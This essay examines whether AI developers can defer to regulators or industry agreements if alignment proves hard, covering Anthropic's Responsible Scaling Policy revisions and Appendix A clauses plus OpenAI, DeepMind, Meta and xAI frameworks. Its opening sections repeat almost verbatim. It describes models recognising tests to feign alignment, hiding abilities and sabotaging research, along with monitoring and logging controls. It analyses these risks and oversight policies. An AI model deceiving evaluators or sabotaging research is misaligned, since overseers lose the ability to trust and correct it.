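# Whether AI developers can rely on regulators or industry agreements if alignment proves hard

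## What is a "hard world", and what have AI developers said they would do in one?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check what it does. The few companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People at Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly that nobody yet knows how to align systems far more capable than humans, and both companies are working towards such systems.

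AI developers may learn to align very capable AI in time. If they don't, we are in a "hard world", where the methods and time they expect to have are not enough. This could be because alignment is impossible, or because AI capabilities grow faster than alignment research progresses, so that dangerous systems are built before developers know how to align them.

When developers discuss what they would do in a hard world, they often point to regulators or to an agreement among themselves. There is a serious argument for deferring in this way, since a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. Deferring is also convenient, because the company doesn't have to do anything until somebody else has acted. How far this answer can be relied on depends partly on what the companies promised, and the exact wording matters a good deal.

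### Why nobody knows how hard alignment is

Much of the difficulty of alignment lies in checking a model's answers. Developers shape a model's behaviour largely through feedback on its answers, from people or other models. This works as long as whoever gives the feedback can tell a good answer from a bad one. Anthropic's essay on its strategy, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), compared the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's. People who supervise a system that knows more than they do may reward misleading advice without noticing, and so train the system to give more of it.

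Testing doesn't settle the matter either. A model that passes every test its developers can devise, including tests that tempt it to misbehave, may be aligned, or it may be capable enough to recognise the tests and pretend to be aligned. Anthropic conceded that such a result would fit either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic ones, and that telling them apart would be nearly impossible without looking inside the model. Some problems might not appear until systems are clever enough to deceive people, in which case good behaviour from today's models is weak evidence about later ones.

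Three years on, insiders at both companies still describe the problem as open. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and was not clearly on track to have one. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. These are judgements, not measurements, but neither man has anything obvious to gain from making his employer look unprepared.

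The time available to solve alignment is as uncertain as its difficulty. Developers are pursuing recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their more capable successors with less and less human work. Some researchers hope that such systems will find new alignment methods, but Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear alignment would fall behind other capabilities. OpenAI is partly counting on AI to help with alignment. Its chief executive Sam Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that they expected to need AI systems working alongside their researchers to make enough progress on it. Developers who find alignment hard might therefore respond by building more capable AI to help with it, which would conflict with slowing down.

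### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views* is the fullest early account from a developer of what it would do if making AI safe proved hard. It divides the range of possible difficulty, from very easy to impossible, into three parts.

In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from a model. The remaining dangers include misuse, job losses and shifts in international power, and Anthropic said it might turn to helping policymakers with those. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic saw its main contribution in these scenarios as identifying the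 risks and spreading safe ways of training powerful systems.

In the pessimistic scenarios, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" because people cannot control or give values to a system more capable than themselves. Anthropic concluded that in such a world "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". The "we" seems to mean humanity, because Anthropic gave itself a narrower job. It would gather as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster, and "sound the alarm so that the world's institutions can channel collective effort" towards preventing dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" case, it suggested, that effort might go into safety research, with AI progress halted in the meantime.

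That near-pessimistic case, which Anthropic described in one sentence, matches the second kind of hard world, where a solution exists but will come late. In both cases, Anthropic would supply the proof and the world at large would stop development. Anthropic did not say in the passage what it would do with its own models between becoming convinced and persuading everyone else, a period that could be long. Elsewhere in the essay, it said it planned to commit to training models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, a plan that led to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

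In an online discussion of the essay, an Anthropic employee declined to give an official figure for how likely the company thought the bad scenarios were, but said that views inside the company averaged out to something like a uniform prior, which gives each possibility roughly equal weight for lack of evidence. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying" and wrote that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against it. The employee also acknowledged that Anthropic's research was, for the moment, focused more on the optimistic end, where an hour of work seemed likely to improve safety the most.

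A critic in that discussion objected that Anthropic had concluded it should keep building larger models even if alignment is nearly impossible, so that it could raise the alarm, yet had said little about how it would do so and had made no binding commitments. The critic also thought there was very little difference between a world in which the alarm comes in time and one in which it comes too late. Anthropic expected that compelling evidence of danger could come only from large models. If that is right, the objection to building them is weaker, because a developer far behind the frontier would have no such evidence to show anyone. But gathering the evidence means approaching the danger, and Anthropic itself had warned that signs of a pessimistic world "may be sudden and hard to spot". The missing plan seems to me the critic's stronger objection.

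## What is a "hard world", and what have AI developers said they would do in one?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check what it does. The few companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People at Anthropic and OpenAI have said that nobody has yet solved alignment for systems far more capable than humans, which both companies are working to build.

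AI developers may solve alignment in time. A hard world is one in which they cannot align very capable AI with the methods and time they expect to have. This could be because alignment is impossible, or because AI capabilities grow faster than progress on alignment, so that dangerous systems are built before developers know how to align them.

When developers discuss what they would do in a hard world, they often defer to regulators or to an agreement among themselves. There is a serious argument for deferring, since a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. It is also convenient, because the company doesn't have to do anything until someone else acts. How far developers can rely on deferring depends partly on what they promised, and the exact wording of those promises matters a good deal.

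### Why nobody knows how hard alignment is

Much of the difficulty lies in checking a model's answers. Developers shape a model's behaviour in large part through feedback on its answers, from people or from other models. This works as long as whoever gives the feedback can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's essay on its strategy, compares the problem to chess, where a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. People who supervise a system that knows more than they do may reward misleading advice without noticing, and so train the system to give more of it.

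Testing doesn't settle the matter either. A model that passes every test its developers can devise, including tests that tempt it to misbehave, may be aligned, or it may be capable enough to recognise the tests and behave well only during them. Anthropic conceded that such a result would fit either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic ones, and that telling them apart would be nearly impossible without looking inside the model. Some problems might not appear until systems are clever enough to deceive people, in which case good behaviour from today's models is weak evidence about later ones.

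Three years on, insiders at both companies still describe alignment as an open problem. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and was not clearly on track to have one. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. These are personal judgements, though neither man has an obvious motive for making his employer look unprepared.

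The time available to solve alignment is as uncertain as its difficulty. Developers are pursuing recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their more capable successors with less and less human work. Some people hope that such systems will find new alignment methods, but Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear alignment would fall behind other capabilities. OpenAI is counting to some extent on AI to help with alignment. Chief executive Sam Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that they expected to need AI systems working alongside their researchers to make enough progress on it. So one possible response to finding alignment hard is to build more capable AI to help with it, which works against slowing down.

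### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Core views* gives an unusually full account, for its date, of what a developer would do if things went badly. In it, Anthropic placed the difficulty of developing safe AI on a spectrum from very easy to impossible and divided that spectrum into three parts.

In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which relies less on human feedback. The remaining dangers include misuse, automation and shifts in international power, and Anthropic said it might turn to helping policymakers with those. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic saw its main contribution here as identifying the risks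 and spreading safe ways of training powerful systems.

In the pessimistic scenarios, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" because people cannot control or give values to a system more capable than themselves. Anthropic concluded that "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems" in such a world. The "we" seems to mean humanity, because the company then gave itself a narrower job. It would gather as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster, and it would "sound the alarm so that the world's institutions can channel collective effort" towards preventing dangerous AI. For a "near-pessimistic" case, it suggested that this effort might go into safety research, with a halt to AI progress in the meantime.

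That near-pessimistic case is the closest to a hard world in which a solution exists but arrives late, and Anthropic described its own role there in a single sentence. In both cases, Anthropic would supply the proof and the world at large would stop development. The company did not say in the passage what it would do with its own models between becoming convinced and persuading everyone else, which could take a long time. Elsewhere in the essay, it said it planned to make commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy came later.

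In an online discussion of the essay, an Anthropic employee declined to give official odds for the scenarios but said that views inside the company averaged out to something like a uniform prior, which puts roughly equal weight on each for lack of evidence. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying" and wrote that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that risk. The employee also acknowledged that Anthropic's research was, for the moment, focused more on the optimistic end, where the company thought extra work would do the most good.

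A critic in that discussion objected that Anthropic planned to keep building larger models even if alignment was nearly impossible, so that it could raise the alarm, yet had said little about how the alarm would work and had made no binding commitments. The critic also thought that a world in which the alarm comes in time differs very little from one in which it comes too late. Anthropic's reason for continuing was that it expected compelling evidence of danger to come only from large models. If that is right, a developer far behind the frontier would have no such evidence to show anyone. But gathering the evidence would then mean getting closer to the danger, and Anthropic itself had warned that signs of a pessimistic world "may be sudden and hard to spot". The complaint about the missing plan is harder still to answer, because Anthropic could have written one while building large models.

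### OpenAI, from stepping aside to slowing the field

OpenAI made a different sort of promise in its 2018 Charter. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the commitment because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

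This is a striking promise for a company to make, and it needs no law or treaty to take effect. But it is triggered by a rival's progress, however hard alignment proves to be. The clause doesn't apply if OpenAI is in the lead, or if the leader is a rival that OpenAI considers reckless. If a careful rival leads, OpenAI joins it, and the combined project continues towards AGI whether or not anyone has solved alignment. The clause could still help by removing one competitor, which could give the leader room to slow down.

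It is unclear whether the promise still stands. In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (2026), which omitted the clause but did not revoke it. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The new principles come closer to the hard-world question than the Charter did. Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to make sure that they had sufficiently solved serious alignment problems "before proceeding further with our work". He did not say what OpenAI would do if the others declined to take part.

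OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published that November between those two documents, addressed the field as a whole. It said that research on safety and alignment could inform global decisions, "like whether the whole field should slow development" to study systems more carefully as they approach recursive self-improvement. OpenAI presented slowing as a decision the world might face, but did not say that it would be necessary or even probable. It was firmer about deployment, saying that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. But an unaligned system can also do harm before deployment, while its developers are still training or testing it.

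OpenAI also said there that models at about the level of late 2025 should mostly face minimal additional regulation. If superintelligence came at a speed that society had never had to cope with, which is the case where deferral would matter most, OpenAI did not expect "typical regulation" to be able to do much. It thought companies would probably need to work closely with the executive branches and safety institutes of several countries.

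By June 2026 the company's leaders had gone beyond raising the question. Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. They said one of its goals should be to make coordinated action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed". Their reason was that the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

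Google DeepMind's most explicit statements have come from its co-founder, Demis Hassabis. He was chief executive until August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*) and is now the company's chair and chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to a newsletter by Robert Wright excerpted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near. The question assumed that no company would hold out, and it was about giving society time to adjust, not about a failure of alignment. His answer still shows that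 he considered such a pause desirable.

In July Hassabis proposed something closer to a regulator. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street brokers under federal oversight. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities and deception. Later, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) noted that the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if that seemed necessary.

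Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, said in September that capabilities must not run ahead of safety. He called a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier AI development without halting research "worth considering", according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Neither he nor Hassabis said in these statements that Google DeepMind would stop on its own. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, wrote "Dario is right" in response to the same proposal, but Infobae pointed out that he didn't specify what Amodei was right about.

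### Three kinds of answer

These statements, and some more recent ones, fall roughly into three kinds: "we would stop", "we would stop if others did", and "the law should make everyone stop".

The plainest example of a developer saying it would stop is in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wrote that he believed it possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not make this conditional on competitors or the law. But in the same sentence he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and the statement applies if Anthropic comes to believe that safe AI is impossible. This covers the pessimistic scenario in *Core views*, but does not clearly cover a world where safe AI is possible but won't be ready in time. Amodei's remedy in that case is to slow down, preferably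 together with everyone else.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set a lower bar for slowing down. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), he wrote that when going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, OpenAI would slow or stop the development or deployment of systems that it could not sufficiently safeguard. That would apply to both sorts of hard world. However, because the commitment covers development or deployment, and slowing or stopping, OpenAI could keep it by delaying a product while continuing to train the model.

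Hassabis's reply at Davos is the clearest case of "we would stop if others did". This is a competitor-contingent commitment, which binds a company only if its competitors accept the same restraint, unlike the unilateral "we would stop". "The law should make everyone stop" commits the speaker to less than either, at least until the law exists. This third category includes the compulsory form of Hassabis's standards body and the appeal to the world's institutions in *Core views*. Altman and Pachocki's international organisation could be a competitor-contingent commitment or a call for legal compulsion, depending on whether it would have the power to compel anyone. The Charter clause fits none of the three categories well, since OpenAI would stop competing but no one would have to stop building.

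A company can hold all three positions without contradicting itself. Lehane came close to this, promising restraint by OpenAI while asking for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. The positions differ in practice when a developer has concluded that alignment is too hard, its rivals are carrying on, and no law has passed. Only "we would stop" specifies what the developer would do then. The other two positions are the two forms of deferral, and they leave the developer free to continue.

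Deferring to regulators or industry agreements works only if a government or a group of rivals acts quickly. In September 2026, while developers were asking for restraint, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the country could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios. Deferral also may not shift responsibility away from developers, because a company that says only governments can end the race still decides for itself whether to train each new model. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, blamed both Anthropic and OpenAI for the race and said that neither was acting responsibly.

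Accounts differ on whether the companies' political conduct helps or hinders the rules they say they need. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI that September of working to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. That same week, Lehane listed independent audits in Massachusetts among the measures OpenAI had supported.

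## What do the companies' written safety policies commit them to?

Frontier developers have also put some of their intentions into written safety policies. A typical policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which stricter safeguards are supposed to apply, and describes those safeguards. The companies write these policies themselves and can change them. But they are more specific than what executives say in essays and interviews, and lawmakers have borrowed from them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the rules that build on such frameworks.

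Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed the most. It began in 2023 with an explicit promise to pause, and in 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with weaker ones that depend partly on what its competitors do.

### The promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined levels of capability and matched each with the safeguards it thought necessary, which it called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless Anthropic had measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic would therefore have to wait if the safeguards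 were late, even if its rivals went ahead.

A footnote to the first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A later footnote, still there in version 2.2, was broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk. If it did so, it would also acknowledge how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to act. Even before the 2026 rewrite, then, a rival's weak safeguards could justify Anthropic lowering its own, but only as an exception.

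Anthropic also gave itself more discretion over time. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and asked instead for a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also doubled the interval between full assessments to six months, and stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Its reasons for these changes included that fixed tests go out of date and that rushed assessments are worse. But the changes made it harder for outsiders to tell when the promise to pause would apply.

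By early 2026, the promise was closer to constraining Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said in its public history of the policy that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was increasingly difficult to rule out a crossing with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them. Two weeks later, Anthropic published a complete rewrite of the policy. It thus gave up its strictest rule at about the time when that rule might have begun to matter. The timing doesn't show that the company was trying to escape the obligation, since it had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

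### A plan for the company and a recommendation for everyone

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic explained the rewrite as a response to a collective-action problem, in which all developers would gain from restraint but each has reason not to be the only one restrained. The risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused to work on safety while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

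It therefore divided its safeguards into two lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of what others do, and one of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but said it would promote them by example, research and lobbying for better policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps this division.

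The lists cover four thresholds. The first two concern models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, of known kinds or new ones. The third concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where a model has enough access and skill to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth is the automation of research and development, at first only in AI. This threshold matters most if alignment proves hard, because AI that speeds up AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

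For this fourth threshold, Anthropic promised to run ambitious security research projects and to log all critical AI development so that AI can search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also promised systematic alignment assessments and better internal testing of its safeguards, with public reports on the results. Its recommendation for the industry was much more demanding, saying that developers should be able to make a strong argument that their models don't have dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Developers should also show that neither the most capable states nor their own chief executives could use the models to cause one.

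Anthropic's own list is mostly work it will carry out, while the recommendation is about the result of that work. If alignment proves hard, Anthropic could do everything on its list and still be unable to show that its models were safe. For known kinds of weapons and for sabotage, it said it expected to meet the industry standard anyway, but did not guarantee it. For automated research, it said only that it expected broadly to lead the industry in reducing risk.

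### What counts as a strong argument

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that each level required. Anthropic decided that such lists were too rigid for future models and now asks how strong a safety argument a developer can make. For sabotage, the argument may at first simply be that the model isn't capable enough to do it. As models improve, the developer would need to combine several kinds of evidence. It might restrict what models can reach inside the company, check their code, monitor their behaviour, and test whether they are able or inclined to deceive people. Once AI systems do much of the research behind the argument, Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence, because the models might have manipulated that research.

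This is a sensible way to handle dangers that nobody can specify yet. A fixed list of controls could give false comfort, because meeting every item wouldn't prove that a model was aligned. The weakness is that nobody has defined "strong". Anthropic acknowledged that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and said the best solution was probably for third parties to judge the arguments of all frontier developers. Until such judges exist, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead.

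Anthropic has to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers whether the company has crossed a threshold, whether it meets the recommended standard, and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because rivals already pose dangers, it must compare itself with them and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that comparison is a major factor in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's stock-market filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, which would make the Trust's approval a weaker check than it appears.

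Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets, "not hard commitments". Such goals can still lead to action. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding more ways round its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons than all the participants in its reward programme for outside testers. In October it announced that it had met the goal almost three months early. However, the company judged its own success, and a goal about misuse by people is easier to check than one about a model's intentions.

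### Appendix A, clause by clause

The promises closest to the old pause are three competitor-contingent commitments, which Anthropic set out in an appendix.

The first applies when Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can. But the delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

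The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then reduce risk at least as well as those competitors do, as far as it can tell, and delay its own highly capable models until it does.

The third clause applies when a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but "will not necessarily delay" anything. It is the only clause of the three that isn't limited to highly capable models.

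Anthropic warned that it would often lack the information to tell whether a clause applied and would have to use its judgement. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to be cautious in other circumstances and "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when no clause required it. Anthropic called this a clarification, because nothing in the February text had stopped it from pausing. The addition gives some indication of Anthropic's intentions, but it commits the company only to strongly considering a pause.

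### Which models are "highly capable"

Most of the appendix depends on the term "highly capable." A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The company reaches that threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically.

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress, measured against both the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI and the rate it would expect without that help. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, together they produce a ninefold gain. Anthropic would then need to see two years' progress in one, or something like an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial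 part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed level or slowed because other sources of progress were drying up. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. AI could therefore take over a large share of the research, with the opportunities for sabotage that brings, before Anthropic had a highly capable model by its own definition.

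*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have crossed it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the second route allows Anthropic to count progress it expects but hasn't yet seen.

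Anthropic has met the threshold, but what this means for the appendix is less clear. The term "highly capable" applies to particular models, and Anthropic hasn't said that any existing model qualifies. The clause about being in the lead also covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently" develop. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or when it expected the acceleration, and it was still evaluating the implications.

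Whether models have crossed a threshold can be a close judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the AI evaluation nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public version of Anthropic's report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner noted that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

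### One case under the current rules

Suppose Anthropic wants a new model to do much of the research on its successor, but cannot make a strong argument that the model won't sabotage the work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, suggests how this could happen. The company's argument at that point relied on several claims together. Its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If a model was misaligned only in certain contexts, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic listed ways it could be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. If its researchers caught the new model hiding its abilities during tests, the first two claims would both be harder to defend.

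Anthropic would have some duties whatever other companies were doing. If it was already using the model internally and determined that the model posed significantly greater risks than any it had publicly analysed, it would have to publish an analysis within 30 days. In its next Risk Report, it would have to say whether it met the recommended standard on sabotage and, if it continued, why the benefits justified the risks. If the model was highly capable and the public report left out information that an outside expert would need to judge the risk, Anthropic would also have to give an external reviewer a fuller version. The reviewer could publish criticism but could not stop the model.

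Anthropic's two delay clauses apply only to highly capable models. The sabotage threshold requires only "moderate capacity" for acting independently and in secret, so a model may cross it well before either clause applies, even if every rival is being careful. Anthropic probably expects the risk from less capable models to be low, which would explain this gap better than the collective-action argument does, because a company whose rivals are all careful wouldn't be holding back alone. METR also judged the risk to be low for the models it reviewed.

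Now suppose that the model is highly capable and Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic must then delay the model until it has a strong argument. But this obligation ends if a rival starts to catch up, whether or not Anthropic has solved the problem, so a six-month lead would require a delay of at most about six months.

If its rivals are close behind and unrestrained, Anthropic has no duty to delay. The second clause doesn't apply if even one rival is about to build a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument, however careful the others are. To go ahead, Anthropic would have to publish its reasons and, if these relied heavily on what rivals were doing, get approval from its board and the Trust. It could also choose to stop.

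If Anthropic's rivals show restraint, its obligations depend on what form that restraint takes. If all of them have built highly capable models and can make strong arguments that those models are safe, the second clause requires Anthropic to delay until it matches them. If alignment is hard, though, nobody may be able to make such arguments, and the clause would fail to apply for the same reason that caution was needed. Rivals might also show restraint by not building these models at all. If Anthropic could verify this, it would have clear evidence of a lead, and the first clause would require it to wait as long as they did.

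So the appendix would commit Anthropic to joining a general halt once its competitors had stopped, but not to stopping at the same time as them. The difference could matter a great deal if every company were waiting for the others to stop first.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI, like Anthropic, lets its safeguards depend on those of its rivals. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has a section on marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what others have already created. This section allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

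These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI needs confirmed evidence about a rival before it can relax its safeguards, whereas Anthropic needs strong evidence about its rivals before it is obliged to delay. So when little is known about other companies, which is likely to be most of the time, OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place and Anthropic may continue. The same version of OpenAI's framework also called for a halt to further development at the highest capability level, "Critical", until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Sabotage would not have triggered these rules by itself, because OpenAI listed the undermining of safeguards among the risks it was still researching and set no threshold for it. In August 2026 the company said it would rewrite its safety rules, so any of these clauses could change.

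Google DeepMind described its dependence on other developers more broadly in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted something similar. It also said that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did so. Anthropic drew a similar distinction a year later, but gave more detail about what it would do in each case. A general warning that a policy may depend on others leaves Google DeepMind more discretion than a list of conditions would.

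In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the framework's "critical" level of risk and Meta could not reduce that risk. The promise had no exception for competitors' actions, but a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's might not qualify. The framework also covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so the promise would not have applied to an AI system that might sabotage its developer's research.

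In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI addressed the loss of control over AI. Its main test was a benchmark called MASK, which measures whether a model under pressure will state something it doesn't believe. A model passed if it was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases. This limit has the advantage of being a fixed number that doesn't depend on what competitors do, but it is very lenient. Honesty on a benchmark is also weak evidence about a model that can recognise the test.

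### The dispute over Anthropic's change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the rewrite in an interview with Time in February 2026. He argued that stopping the training of AI models wouldn't help anyone, and that with AI advancing so rapidly, it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself unilaterally while its competitors raced ahead. This general argument against slowing down alone supports an exception for when rivals continue, which Anthropic already had in its footnote. It gives less support to removing the promise and requiring delay only in exceptional cases.

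Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new policy, defended it more fully in a personal post when it came out. He said he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. He accepted that people had nevertheless got the impression that the company could not back out of its commitments, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. He also thought that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

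Replacing a promise that a company doesn't expect to keep has some merit, because employees, customers and governments can plan better if they know that Anthropic won't necessarily stop. But Karnofsky's defence also shows how little readers could have relied on the original promise, and the new promises are no harder to revise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic may publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

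Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time he was worried that danger could rise gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. The old levels were crude, but a company that reached one without its safeguards ready would have had to stop and explain itself. Under a policy built on regular risk assessments, the risk may look only slightly worse in each report than in the last. Anthropic's remaining thresholds could still set off an alarm, but so far the most important one has led only to a sentence in a stock-market filing and a promise of further reports.

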